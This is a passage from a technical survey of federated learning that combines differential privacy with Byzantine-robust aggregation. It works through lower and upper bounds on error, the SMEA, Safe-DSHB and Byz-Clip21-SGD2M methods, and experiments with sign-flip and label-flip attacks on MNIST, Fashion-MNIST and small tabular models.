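The case for the mean is probably stronger with a trusted server. If the server clips every message to length C, even a Byzantine message lies within 2C of the honest mean, so the plain mean is off by at most 2aC. Sign flips then satisfy the kind of bound that Peng and colleagues could assume only for wrong labels. The mean also requires less privacy noise than the median. Its advantage still depends on heterogeneity, because a robust rule has more to gain once honest gradients are much shorter than C and similar to one another.

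Differential privacy should also narrow the gap that Boudou and colleagues found on new data, because it directly limits the influence of a single record. For a loss between 0 and 1, changing one honest record can change the expected loss by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, provided the corrupted workers see only privatised messages and models. This bound is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it is 1.7, but the loss can never change by more than 1, so the argument helps only under very strong privacy.

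In Peng and colleagues' theorems, the effect of random variation fades as the number of rounds grows. Under a fixed privacy budget, the variance of the privacy noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the effect no longer fades and the convergence rates do not apply unchanged to private training.

Of the designed attacks, the one with chosen labels seems the most likely to work under private training, because its gradients are already of ordinary length and noise would hide them further. The designed images made training diverge only when nothing limited the size of a step, and clipping would remove much of that danger. Warning signs such as the loss would be harder to use. Private models are less sure of their predictions, which should make the losses for right and wrong labels more similar, and reporting those losses to the server would use up some of the privacy budget.

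## Theorems on robustness when each worker adds its own noise

When workers add the privacy noise themselves, honest messages become very long, and a corrupted worker can send one just as long without standing out. Suppose each of 100 workers clips its gradient to length at most 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a million coordinates. The noise has length about 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100, so an honest message does too. If ten corrupted workers each send a vector of length 100 in the same direction, they shift the average by 10, while the gradients of the 90 honest workers together shift it by at most 0.9.

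The honest workers' noise also moves the average, by about 9.5 in this example, but in a new random direction every round. Over 100 rounds, this noise adds up to a length of about 95, the honest workers' signal to at most 90, and the corrupted messages to 1,000.

Clipping the messages again at the server does not help. A threshold of 1 would shrink an honest message a hundredfold, leaving 0.01 of signal, while a corrupted worker could still send an attack of length 1. The corrupted workers would still outweigh the honest signal by 11 to 1.

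Only a worker that departs from the procedure can use this room. A worker with flipped labels or noisy images still clips its gradients and adds the noise, so ten such workers push the average the wrong way by at most 0.1. A plain sign flip does no more, because reversed noise is just as random as the original. With 10% of workers corrupted in these ways, at least 0.8 of the signal survives, as it would with a trusted server, although the noise is much larger. Allouah and colleagues cite a related 2022 result that local privacy and robustness do not interfere when corrupted workers change only their data and then randomise it honestly. That result covers a simpler task, in which the server queries each worker once, rather than training. The theorems in this section concern Byzantine workers, which can depart from the procedure.

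### Batches that grow with the model

The first theoretical study of the combination came to a discouraging conclusion. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, started from an existing criterion called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. It requires that, with up to f Byzantine workers, the output of the aggregation rule points on average roughly along the true gradient and does not vary too wildly. The only known way to verify this was to check that honest gradients vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. With privacy noise, the check becomes

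√(V + 8dC² · log(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²)) ≤ k · ‖true gradient‖

where V is the variance of an honest gradient before noise, d is the number of parameters, C is the clipping threshold and b is the number of records in a worker's batch. The constant k depends on the aggregation rule and on the share of Byzantine workers. Here (ε, δ) is the budget for a single round, not for the whole run.

The true gradient is never longer than C, so the right-hand side is bounded, while the noise on the left grows with √d/b. The batch therefore has to grow with the square root of the model's size, or the tolerated share of Byzantine workers has to shrink. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues say that each worker needs a batch of more than 5,000 records. That figure is √d, without the constants from their proof. With those constants, tolerating 10% Byzantine workers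 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ takes about 17,000 records. Both figures are for minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together and has the largest k of the rules they compare. For Krum and the median, the batch has to grow with √(nd), where n is the number of workers.

Another experiment used a model with only 69 parameters, trained to recognise phishing websites. Five of the 11 workers were Byzantine, and they either used the Little is Enough attack or sent the average honest gradient with its sign flipped and its length cut to a tenth. With batches of 10 records, the noise alone disrupted training. With batches of 50, the attack alone or the noise alone did little harm, but the two together made the model noticeably worse. With batches of 500, even the two together did little harm.

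The formula predicts this pattern fairly well. With 5 of 11 workers Byzantine, k is 0.42, and a batch can pass the check only if it has at least 207/ε records. Since ε was below 1, a batch of 50 fails, while a batch of 500 can pass for ε above about 0.42. Guerraoui and colleagues describe the result as an antagonism that is hard to resolve in practice rather than a strict impossibility.

In a follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the check fails for every rule and every batch size once there is any privacy noise. The true gradient shrinks to zero near a minimum but the noise does not, so the inequality must fail somewhere. They therefore required it to hold only where the gradient is longer than some η, and proved that training then reaches a point where the gradient is about η long. Larger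 batches allow a smaller η. In their analysis, batch size affects the final error only when privacy noise and Byzantine workers are both present.

The follow-up tested a network with 79,510 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with 3 or 6 Byzantine workers out of 15. Without an attack, private training reached close to 80% accuracy at most batch sizes. Under all but the mildest attacks, private training needed batches of at least 1,000 records to match the accuracy it reached with batches of about 50 when every worker was honest. With 6 workers running the Little is Enough attack and ε = 0.05 per round, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500.

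Some of these runs reached reasonable accuracy although they violated even the relaxed condition. Passing the check guarantees that a rule is safe, but other rules may be safe too, so the growth of the batch is a limit of the proof technique and not necessarily of training. The check also applies to each round separately. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) argues for guarantees about the whole run instead, and proposes that workers send their momentum, which averages out random variation before the server compares messages. Allouah and colleagues cite that paper when they call the older criterion restrictive. Four of the follow-up's five authors co-wrote the Allouah paper, and in a note they later added to the follow-up, they call its model of resilience "restrictive" and direct readers to the newer analysis.

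### The error that no method can avoid

Allouah and colleagues judge a method only by its final model's excess loss, the amount by which its average loss on the honest workers' data exceeds the lowest possible value. Each of the n workers holds m records, up to f workers are Byzantine, and the model has d parameters. Each honest worker's messages over the whole run must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any one of its records. The heterogeneity G² is an upper bound on the mean squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their average.

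Under these conditions, the excess loss is at least of the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

up to logarithmic factors. The terms have separate causes:

- **Privacy cost**, d/(ε²nm²). This remains when every worker is honest. It grows with the number of parameters, since each coordinate needs noise, and falls as more workers join and their noise averages out.
- **Joint cost**, (f/n)/(ε²m²). This appears only when there are both noise and Byzantine workers. More workers do not reduce it if the corrupted share stays the same.
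- **Heterogeneity cost**, (f/n)G². This remains without any privacy, because a corrupted worker can pass for an honest one with unusual data, as in the earlier example of ten workers whose data favoured 0 or 9.

The formula gives the following values for 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, with 1,000 records each, a model with 10,000 parameters, and G = 1. The values leave out constants and logarithms, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

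| ε for the whole run | Privacy cost | Joint cost | Heterogeneity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.2 |
| 0.0067 | 2.2 | 0.0045 | 0.2 |

The ratio of the error from combining privacy and robustness to the error from privacy alone is f/d, where f is the number of corrupted workers and d is the number of parameters. With 20 corrupted workers, the ratio is 0.002 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 0.00002 for one with a million. The conflict between privacy and robustness is therefore small for any large model, at least for the best possible method. It matters when corrupted workers outnumber parameters. If 100 of 1,000 workers were corrupted while training the 69-parameter phishing model, the joint error would be about 1.4 times the privacy error.

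The formula therefore suggests that heterogeneity is the main source of damage from Byzantine workers for most models. Reducing G from 1 to 0.1 would lower its contribution from 0.2 to 0.002, which is still 20 times the contribution from privacy at ε = 1.

#### How the proof works

The proof turns any good distributed method into a method for estimating the average of one private dataset of m records, a simpler problem with a known lower bound on its error. With a privacy budget of ε, the squared error of such an estimate is at least of the order of d/(ε²m²).

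To derive the privacy cost, Allouah and colleagues give all n workers the same dataset. The distributed method then uses that dataset n times, so its combined budget is about ε√n by the rules for adding up privacy losses. Replacing ε with ε√n in the known result gives d/(ε²nm²).

The proof for the error that privacy and corruption cause jointly uses a different arrangement of data, with a single parameter. One worker holds the real dataset, f workers hold only the value −1, and the other n − f − 1 hold only +1. Because any f workers could be corrupted, the server's answer has to be close to the average over every possible group of n − f workers, so the server cannot simply average away the noisy worker that holds the real dataset. Allouah and colleagues show that such an answer also reveals the average of the real dataset, with an error at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times as large as the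 method's own. That average belongs to one worker with budget ε, so no method can estimate it with a squared error below the order of 1/(ε²m²). The method's own error must therefore be at least (f + 1)/(n − f) times that.

#### How small ε has to be

The full theorem assumes that

ε ≤ 1 / (4 · √(2n · ln(m + 1)))

For n = 100 and m = 1,000, the right-hand side is 1/149, or about 0.0067. This limit is far stricter than any budget in the experiments described so far, most of which used an ε between 0.3 and 10 for a whole run. The assumption is needed only for the privacy cost, where the combined budget ε√n has to stay small. The proof for the joint cost allows any ε below 1, and the heterogeneity cost does not involve ε. According to Allouah and colleagues, a different proof technique would remove the restriction but slightly weaken the bound, by a factor of about log m.

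The theorem also applies only to methods whose error is below (f + 1)/(100(n − f)), which is 0.0026 when 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine. Where the formula gives a larger value, as it does for the error due to privacy in the last row of the table, the theorem implies only that every method has an error of at least about 0.0026.

### Safe-DSHB and SMEA

A lower limit is informative only if some method comes close to it. Allouah and colleagues' method, Safe-DSHB (safe distributed stochastic heavy ball, after an older name for momentum), does so for strongly convex losses. In each round:

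1. The server sends the current parameters to all workers.
2. Each honest worker draws a batch of b records, clips each record's gradient to length C and averages the results.
3. The worker adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. For the usual long runs, the standard deviation is proportional to C · √(T · log(1/δ)) / (mε), where T is the number of rounds.
4. The worker updates its momentum, β times the old momentum plus (1 − β) times the new noisy gradient, and sends it to the server.
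5. The server combines the momentums by the rule SMEA and takes a step.

Momentum makes honest messages easier to tell from corrupted ones. With β = 0.99, averaging over many rounds reduces the length of the noise by a factor of about 14. In the opening example, the noise in an honest message would fall from 100 to 7, while the signal would stay near 1 as long as the true gradient changed slowly. A corrupted worker that still sent a vector of length 100 would then stand out. Momentum is also essential to the proof. Under a fixed privacy budget, the variance of the noise grows in proportion to T, so its effect on the final error has to shrink at least as fast as 1/T. The previous best analysis for strongly convex losses did not achieve that rate.

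In SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), the server considers every possible group of n − f messages and computes each group's variance along the direction in which its messages vary most. This variance is the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix. The server then returns the average of the group with the smallest such eigenvalue.

This suits privacy noise, which is spread evenly over all directions. An honest message in the opening example has length 100, but very little of that length lies along any one direction chosen in advance. Ten corrupted messages that point the same way create a large variance along that direction, even if each has an ordinary length and distance from every honest message.

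The guarantee for SMEA makes the advantage precise. If S is the set of honest workers, then

‖output − average of S‖² ≤ κ · (largest eigenvalue of the covariance of S)

with κ = 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, κ is 0.56. The noise in the opening example, before any momentum, has a total variance of 10,000 over a million coordinates, but the largest eigenvalue of its covariance across 90 workers is only about 113. SMEA's output therefore lies within √(0.56 × 113) ≈ 8 of the honest average. A rule with the same κ whose bound depended on the total variance would guarantee only a distance of 75. The honest average itself contains noise of length 10.5, so the most the attackers can shift SMEA's output in one round is comparable to the shift from noise alone.

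For the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, the best available bounds multiply the error caused jointly by privacy noise and Byzantine workers by d. This joint error is then f times the error from privacy noise alone, instead of f/d times. With 20 Byzantine workers, the guarantee for these two rules is about 20 times worse than for private training with honest workers. This comparison is between guarantees, and the rules may differ less in practice.

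SMEA searches all groups of n − f workers, and Allouah and colleagues give its worst-case running time as the number of groups times d³. There are 7 groups when one of 7 workers may be corrupted, 455 when 3 of 15 may be, and 17 trillion when 10 of 100 may be. SMEA can't be run at the scale of the opening example, so the limit is known to be reachable, but not by a practical method of this kind. CAF, a later filter, is an efficient variant. SMEA's guarantee also weakens quickly as the Byzantine share approaches one half, with κ rising to 1.8 at 20% and 24 at 40%.

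The upper bound holds for ordinary values of ε, up to log(1/δ), and matches the lower bound except for a factor of log(1/δ) in the privacy term. It assumes that gradients are never longer than C, so clipping does not distort them. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which Allouah and colleagues prove only an upper bound, and no matching lower bound is known. This upper bound limits the squared length of the gradient at the end of training. The privacy and joint terms appear under a square root, so a privacy term of 0.0001 becomes 0.01. Allouah and colleagues ran only small accuracy tests and describe the results as encouraging.

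### More noise, then less, in the error on new data

The bounds so far concern the loss on the honest workers' own records. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies how worker-side noise affects the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen records. It analyses the algorithm of Allouah and colleagues without its momentum. As in the same group's 2025 stability paper, the central quantity is how much a change to one honest training record can alter the expected loss on any record.

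For convex losses, they prove that this sensitivity is at most of the order of

γC²T · [ 1/((n − f)m) + √κ + √κ · (σ/C) · √(1 + d/(n − f)) ]

where γ is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. With no Byzantine workers, κ is zero and only 1/((n − f)m) is left in the brackets. Byzantine workers add √κ, as the 2025 paper had found, and the last term comes from Byzantine workers and noise together. It grows with the noise.

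One of the paper's experiments trains 50 parameters for 600 rounds on 7 workers, one of them Byzantine, with 200 records each. Without corruption, the bracketed part of the bound is less than 0.001. The Byzantine worker alone adds 0.98. At the noise level that corresponds to ε = 3.4 for δ = 10⁻⁵, the joint term adds another 1.04, so the noise roughly doubles the bound.

This is surprising because differential privacy limits the influence of each record, which normally keeps a model from relying too much on its training data. The explanation lies in the attack that Boudou and colleagues use to prove that the increase is unavoidable. It has two phases:

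1. The Byzantine workers send harmless messages and watch the honest ones. They already know every honest record except one, and they try to work out whether that record is in the data. This is called membership inference.
2. If they conclude that it is, they push the model in a chosen direction as hard as SMEA allows.

A single record then determines which way the model moves, so training is unstable. The harm depends on the chance that the membership inference succeeds times the size of the push. More noise lowers that chance but allows a larger push, because SMEA tolerates deviations about as large as the spread of the honest messages.

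With weak privacy, the membership inference succeeds with a fair probability at every noise level, so the growing push makes the sensitivity rise in proportion to σ. With strong privacy, the chance of success falls in proportion to ε. The push can't keep growing to make up for this, because the analysis confines the parameters to a bounded region, where the loss has a maximum. The sensitivity then falls roughly as 1/σ, consistent with the general bound e^ε − 1 + δ from the previous section. That bound also holds under weak privacy, but it is too loose there to prevent the initial rise.

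The change comes when ε/√ln(1/δ) drops below a constant that the theory does not determine. This corresponds to a noise level σ of order C√T/m.

Boudou and colleagues looked for the rise and fall in experiments with 7 workers holding 200 records each. They trained logistic regression on artificial data and on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, at nine noise levels. By the paper's formula, with δ = 10⁻⁵, these levels run from ε = 27 down to about 0.1. In each round, a single Byzantine worker searched for the most damaging message that would still get past SMEA. In the convex tasks, the gap between training and test loss first grew roughly linearly with the noise and then shrank. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar but harder to interpret. On artificial data with weak privacy, models with more parameters had larger gaps, but the gaps did not follow the square-root growth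 that the theory suggests. The attack was much more severe with three Byzantine workers than with one or two.

These experiments support the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it, because their attacker did not carry out membership inference. They are also very small, because SMEA is too slow to run with many workers. Individual runs varied so much that the pattern appeared only after averaging over many datasets and random seeds.

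A model can have a small gap on new data and still be inaccurate. With very strong noise, it learns almost nothing from its records, so it does equally badly on old and new data and has almost no gap. The total error is the gap plus the training error, and by the bounds of Allouah and colleagues the training error keeps rising as ε falls, so strong noise does not make the model accurate. Boudou and colleagues add that practical privacy budgets usually lie in the weak-privacy range, where more noise increases both the gap and the training error. They suggest relaxing the threat model, either with cryptographic limits on what a worker can send or with noise that honest workers coordinate among themselves.

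### Why a trusted server changes the result

If a trusted server sees the raw data and adds the noise itself, privacy can produce robustness. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, prove it with the group privacy argument used earlier for a few corrupted records. Suppose a private method gives a good answer on clean data except with probability β. After k records change, the probability of a bad answer is at most

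e^(εk) · (β + kδ)

The factor e^(εk) is very large when k is a fixed share of the data, but a small enough β can offset it. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and β = one in a million, changing 100 records raises the chance of a bad answer to at most 2.2%. If the dataset has 1,000 records, the method therefore withstands 10% corruption without any robust rule. At ε = 1, the same bound would require a β of about 10⁻⁴⁵.

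Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private methods for many basic statistical problems achieve such tiny failure probabilities, although often only with impractical amounts of computation. Running an ordinary method repeatedly and combining the answers would not achieve them, because each repetition uses up more of the privacy budget.

The requirement on δ is harder to meet in machine learning. With δ = 10⁻⁵ in the example above, the limit becomes 22, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the δ term below 1% would require δ under 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the required δ shrinks exponentially as the group grows. DP-SGD is normally run with δ around 10⁻⁵, so the theorem does not give it this protection.

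The argument from group privacy fails completely when each worker adds its own noise, because group privacy does not cover a worker that skips clipping and adds no noise.

#### From robustness to privacy

The reverse also holds under a trusted server. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, give a general recipe for turning a robust estimator into a private one. For every possible answer θ, the server counts how many records it would have to change before the robust estimator returned something close to θ. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

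exp(−ε · number of changes needed)

For the median of 101 numbers, answers close to the median need no changes and get the full weight of 1. An answer that would take 20 changes gets a weight of 0.14 at ε = 0.1 and two billionths at ε = 1. Changing one record alters the number of changes each answer needs by at most one, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Scaling the weights to add up to one contributes at most another factor of e^ε, so drawing an answer at random with these weights satisfies differential privacy with a budget of 2ε. Robustness makes the draw accurate, because if a few changes cannot move the estimator far from the truth, every answer that needs only a few changes is close to the truth.

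For the mean of a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with error α and a true mean no longer than R, the recipe needs a number of samples of the order of

d/α² + d/(αε) + d · log(R)/ε

The first term is the number of samples needed for accuracy α without privacy. For d = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, it is 10,000, and the second term adds 1,000. The method also tolerates a corrupted share of samples comparable to α. In general it takes an impractical amount of computation, but Hopkins and colleagues found versions for Gaussian data that run in polynomial time.

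*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness does not automatically bring privacy. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness makes sense only under assumptions about how the honest data arose. Privacy also has to hide ordinary records, while a robust rule need only resist outliers. Hopkins and colleagues therefore speak of a potential equivalence between robustness and privacy for sufficiently well-behaved problems. In one example they give, estimating a mean accurately in every coordinate, their general recipe needs far more samples in high dimensions than a more specific analysis requires.

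Most of this work estimates a property of the distribution behind the data, but the server in distributed training needs the average of the gradients it received. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) shows that robust estimators can still be converted into private ones when the target is a property of the data themselves, including their mean. That brings the theory closer to a single round of training, but the method requires the server to examine all the raw values together, so it cannot be used when workers send only noisy messages.

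#### Protecting whole workers

For complete training runs with a trusted server, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, study worker-level privacy. They prove that the squared length of the gradient at the end of training is at least of the order of

(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · dG² · log(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

The bound does not depend on m, the number of records per worker. In the worst case, a worker's records are all copies of one another, so extra records neither improve the model nor make the worker easier to hide. The heterogeneity term is the same as in the bound of Allouah and colleagues.

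With 250 of 1,000 workers Byzantine, the privacy cost is 2.2 times as high as with none, mostly because the number of honest workers falls to 750. So in this setting privacy and robustness do not help each other, but the penalty for combining them is small. Xiang and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one for worker-level privacy, in which workers add correlated noise so that no trusted server is needed. When the model is large, 250 Byzantine workers multiply the privacy cost by about 250 in the earlier method's guarantee, compared with 1.25 in the guarantee of Xiang and colleagues. Both figures come from upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller.

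Their method uses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. For strongly convex losses, it reaches the lower limit apart from a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. The trimmed mean needs much less privacy noise than the median, because a change in one worker's value moves it by at most that change divided by n − 2f. With 1,000 workers and 250 values trimmed at each end, that is 1/500 of the change, twice as much as for the plain average.

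The server also mixes each worker's message with the previous round's noisy result before it applies the trimmed mean. That result is already private, so only the new part of the mixture needs noise. Xiang and colleagues show that, for non-convex losses, the noise term in their guarantee would grow without limit during training if the server skipped this step. Even with the mixing, a gap remains between their upper and lower bounds for these losses.

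In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they corrupted 250 of 1,000 workers with four attacks and gave each worker images of only two classes. When the server added noise for worker-level privacy, the trimmed mean was the most accurate robust rule. Centred clipping was the only other rule to reach useful accuracy within their method. Like the trimmed mean, it requires less noise as the number of workers grows.

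## Experiments with robust aggregation of noisy worker gradients

SMEA does best in the theorems above, but it is too slow for all but the smallest systems, so most experiments use faster rules. The most detailed experiments come from *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, which proposes the training method Byz-Clip21-SGD2M and tests it on MNIST against two simpler methods. Workers in all three methods clip and add noise before sending anything.

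### Double momentum and clipped differences

Ordinary private training clips whole gradients, while Byz-Clip21-SGD2M clips only the part of the gradient that the worker has not yet reported. Each worker keeps a running average v of its gradients and a record g of what it has reported so far. A round in the experiments goes as follows:

1. The server updates the model and sends it to the workers.
2. Each worker computes a gradient on a batch and updates v to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new gradient. This is the first momentum.
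3. The worker clips the difference v − g to length τ, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result.
4. The worker adds 0.01 of the clipped difference, without the noise, to g.
5. The server keeps its own copy m of each worker's record and adds 0.01 of the noisy message to it. This is the second momentum.
6. The server combines the n copies by a robust rule and uses the result for its next step.

Suppose a worker's gradient stays at length 5 and τ is 1. Ordinary clipping would report a gradient of length 1 in every round. Here g grows by 0.01 a round and reaches length 4 after 400 rounds. From then on, the difference between the gradient and g is at most τ, so clipping has no effect and g closes the remaining gap. Clipping therefore delays the report but doesn't permanently distort it. As a result, the convergence proof doesn't need Allouah and colleagues' assumption that gradients have a maximum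 length.

The first momentum smooths the variation between batches, and the second limits the privacy noise. The server adds up the messages it receives, including their noise, and the weight of 0.01 keeps the summed noise from overwhelming the model.

With 60,000 images split among 25 workers and batches of 32, one pass over the data takes 75 rounds, so the 60 passes in the label-flip test take 4,500. By the paper's formula, the noise in each coordinate of a message is then about 63 times the clipping threshold at ε = 3 and about 8 times the threshold at ε = 23.

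The method's main advantage may be that its robust rule compares sums over many rounds. If the gradient keeps its direction and its length stays above τ, the signal in m grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows only with the square root. By the end of the run at ε = 3, the ratio of the noise per coordinate to the length of the signal is about 0.9. The ratio is 63 for a rule that compares single messages, and about 14 for one that compares ordinary momentums with a weight of 0.1 on the newest gradient. Real gradients change direction, so the true advantage is smaller.

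For G honest workers, a corrupted share α and d parameters, the paper bounds the average squared length of the gradient by an expression that grows with

R = √d / (√G · ε) + √(cα) · √d / ε + √(cα)

where c depends on the aggregation rule. The first term comes from privacy alone, the last from corruption alone, and the middle one from both together. When 5 of 25 workers are corrupted, the middle term is 2√c times the first, so this guarantee is far less favourable than the one for SMEA, where the joint cost is negligible in a large model.

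### Averaging each message with its nearest neighbours

All three methods in the comparison use the same two-step rule. The first step, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each worker's vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself, where f is the number of corrupted workers. The second takes the coordinate-wise median of the n averages. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for robust federated learning, describes this mixing as a way to make honest updates more alike before the robust rule combines them.

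In the earlier example with five workers, four honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and the fifth sends −4.0. With f = 1, the four values nearest to each honest value, counting itself, are the four honest ones, so mixing replaces each with their average, 1.0. The corrupted value becomes the average of −4.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, which is −0.3. The median of the five results is 1.0, equal to the honest average, while the median without mixing would be 0.9.

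### Enlarged sign flips and label flips on MNIST

The two competitors are Byz-Clip-SGD, which is ordinary private training with the robust rule in place of the average, and a modified version of Safe-DSHB. It clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each record's gradient and uses the two-step rule instead of SMEA. The results therefore provide little evidence of how Safe-DSHB performs as Allouah and colleagues designed it.

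In the first test, 20 honest workers split the MNIST data between them, and additional corrupted workers each sent an enlarged sign flip, −10 times the average of the honest messages. Privacy budgets ranged from ε = 3 to ε = 23, with δ = 0.0004. Byz-Clip21-SGD2M matched or beat both competitors in every setting, for a convolutional network and a simpler fully connected one.

The second test divided MNIST among 25 workers, and the corrupted ones flipped labels by changing each label y to 9 − y. At the same privacy budgets, all three methods lost more accuracy as the number of corrupted workers grew, which had not happened with the enlarged sign flips. Byz-Clip21-SGD2M was usually the most accurate, in most settings by a substantial margin. The paper presents both sets of results as graphs and gives no accuracy figures.

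The two-step rule probably explains why only the label flips became more harmful with more corrupted workers. When noise dominates, the squared distance between two honest messages is about 2V, where V is the average squared length of the noise in one message. The corrupted message is the average of 20 honest messages multiplied by −10. Averaging reduces the squared length of the noise to V/20 and the multiplication raises it to 5V, so the squared distance from an honest message to the corrupted one is 7V. All the honest workers are therefore closer to each other than to any attacker, and if the server knows f, the rule returns exactly the average of the 20 honest messages, however many attackers there are. If a worker with flipped labels clips and adds noise as instructed, its message is about as far from the honest ones as they are from each other, so the rule cannot pick it out unless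 the noise is weak.

The designs differ in another way that makes label flips look worse. The sign-flip test added corrupted workers to 20 honest ones that held the whole dataset, whereas the label-flip test replaced honest workers with corrupted ones. If 10 of the 25 workers are corrupted, only 36,000 correctly labelled images remain, and even a server that removed every corrupted message would have 15 noisy messages to average instead of 25. The difference in results therefore does not show that label flips are worse than sign flips under differential privacy.

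#### Less noise at the same ε

These tests did not use the noise reduction that Abadi and colleagues' formula allows when each round samples only a small share of the records. A repeat of the label-flip test used this reduction, half as many passes over the data and a modified method, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M+. The modified method clips each record's gradient and adds the noise before the first momentum, and it has no proof of convergence. By the paper's formulas, the noise at ε = 3 is about a hundred times smaller relative to the clipping threshold than in the first label-flip test. Even ε = 0.1 requires less noise in the repeat than ε = 8 did in the first test.

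The differences between methods became smaller. With 1 or 5 of the 25 workers corrupted, the three methods did about equally well on the fully connected network, though Safe-DSHB was slightly ahead at ε = 0.1. With 10 corrupted, the new method was clearly better at ε = 0.3, 1 and 3, but worse than both competitors at ε = 0.1. On the convolutional network, it was only marginally better when many workers were corrupted, and slightly worse at ε = 0.1. The paper found no significant difference on CIFAR-10 and did not report those results.

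The stated privacy budgets cover a single training run. The first two tests used 30 combinations of learning rate and clipping threshold for each method, and choosing the best of them uses additional privacy budget. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the final model's total privacy loss is higher than the ε in the graphs.

### Safe-DSHB on a small model

Allouah and colleagues tested Safe-DSHB with SMEA on the phishing task from the previous section, using logistic regression with 69 parameters. Three of the 7 workers (43%) were corrupted. The honest workers added noise at three levels, which gave ε = 1.14, 0.32 and 0.19 over all 400 rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁴. In the sign-flip test, the corrupted workers sent the negative of the average honest gradient, and in the label-flip test, they swapped the two labels.

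Under both sign flips and label flips, final accuracy was around 80% at the two weaker privacy levels and around 75% at ε = 0.19. Under label flips, the training loss eventually matched that of private training with only honest workers at all three privacy levels. Allouah and colleagues do not report this for sign flips, which suggests that label flips did slightly less harm here. Replacing SMEA with a faster filter gave similar results.

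The noise was mild compared with that in the MNIST tests. Each message had noise of 0.08, 0.16 or 0.24 per coordinate, which gives a total length of about 0.7, 1.3 or 2.0, while the clipped gradients had a length of at most 1. Momentum then reduced this noise about fourteenfold, as in the earlier example. The experiment shows that flips by almost half the workers can be nearly harmless if the model is small enough for the noise to average out. It does not show how much SMEA contributed, because Allouah and colleagues did not test plain averaging with corrupted workers.

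The 2021 follow-up by Guerraoui and colleagues included a related attack, in which the corrupted workers sent the reverse of the average honest gradient. On Fashion-MNIST, with 3 of 15 workers corrupted and ε = 0.2 per round, the four robust rules they tested performed almost alike. With 6 corrupted and ε = 0.05 per round, the rules differed significantly, and minimum-diameter averaging did best. Over 300 rounds, the standard composition theorem gives a total ε of about 30 for the first run and 5 for the second, so the second run's privacy level is closer to that of the MNIST tests than its per-round ε suggests.

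### Where the trimmed mean stops helping

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) compares a robust rule with the plain average under both noise and corruption, which none of the tests described so far does. It uses 12,000 simulated records meant to resemble fraud detection and clinical risk scoring data. Each record has 24 features, and about 70% of the records belong to the larger of two classes. Five of the 20 workers sent updates with the sign flipped and the length doubled. In the proposed method, DP-BR-FedAvg, each worker clips its update and adds noise, and the server takes a trimmed mean that drops 30% of the values at each end.

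| Method | Corrupted workers | Accuracy | F1 score on the smaller class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no noise | none | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain average, no noise | 25% | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Plain average, noise | 25% | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean, no noise | 25% | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean, noise (DP-BR-FedAvg) | 25% | 65.1% | 0.119 |

The F1 score combines the share of the smaller class that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Under attack, DP-BR-FedAvg's F1 score was four to five times as high as the plain average's, and Nayak bases the case for the method on this score. But the method's accuracy was slightly below that of the plain average, and below the 70% that a model would score by always predicting the larger class. The trimmed mean clearly helped without noise, but adding noise removed most of the benefit.

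When Nayak varied the noise, the private trimmed mean was clearly better than the private average at low noise, but its advantage narrowed once ε fell below about 10. The formula behind that figure assumes each worker takes part in one round in 20, but the algorithm uses every worker in every round. For the main experiment, the formula gives ε ≈ 9.3. With full participation it gives 186, and standard accounting, which includes a term the formula omits, gives more than 900. The advantage therefore began to narrow when the noise per coordinate was about 0.19 times the clipping threshold, which is too little noise to provide meaningful privacy.

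A calculation for one coordinate shows why the advantage disappears. Suppose there are many workers, each honest worker's value is 1, and a quarter of the workers flip the sign of theirs. All workers add noise with standard deviation s. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the median divided by that of the plain average, so values above 1 favour the median. The trimmed mean lies between the two rules.

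| Noise s | Flip with doubled length (−2) | Plain flip (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.88 |
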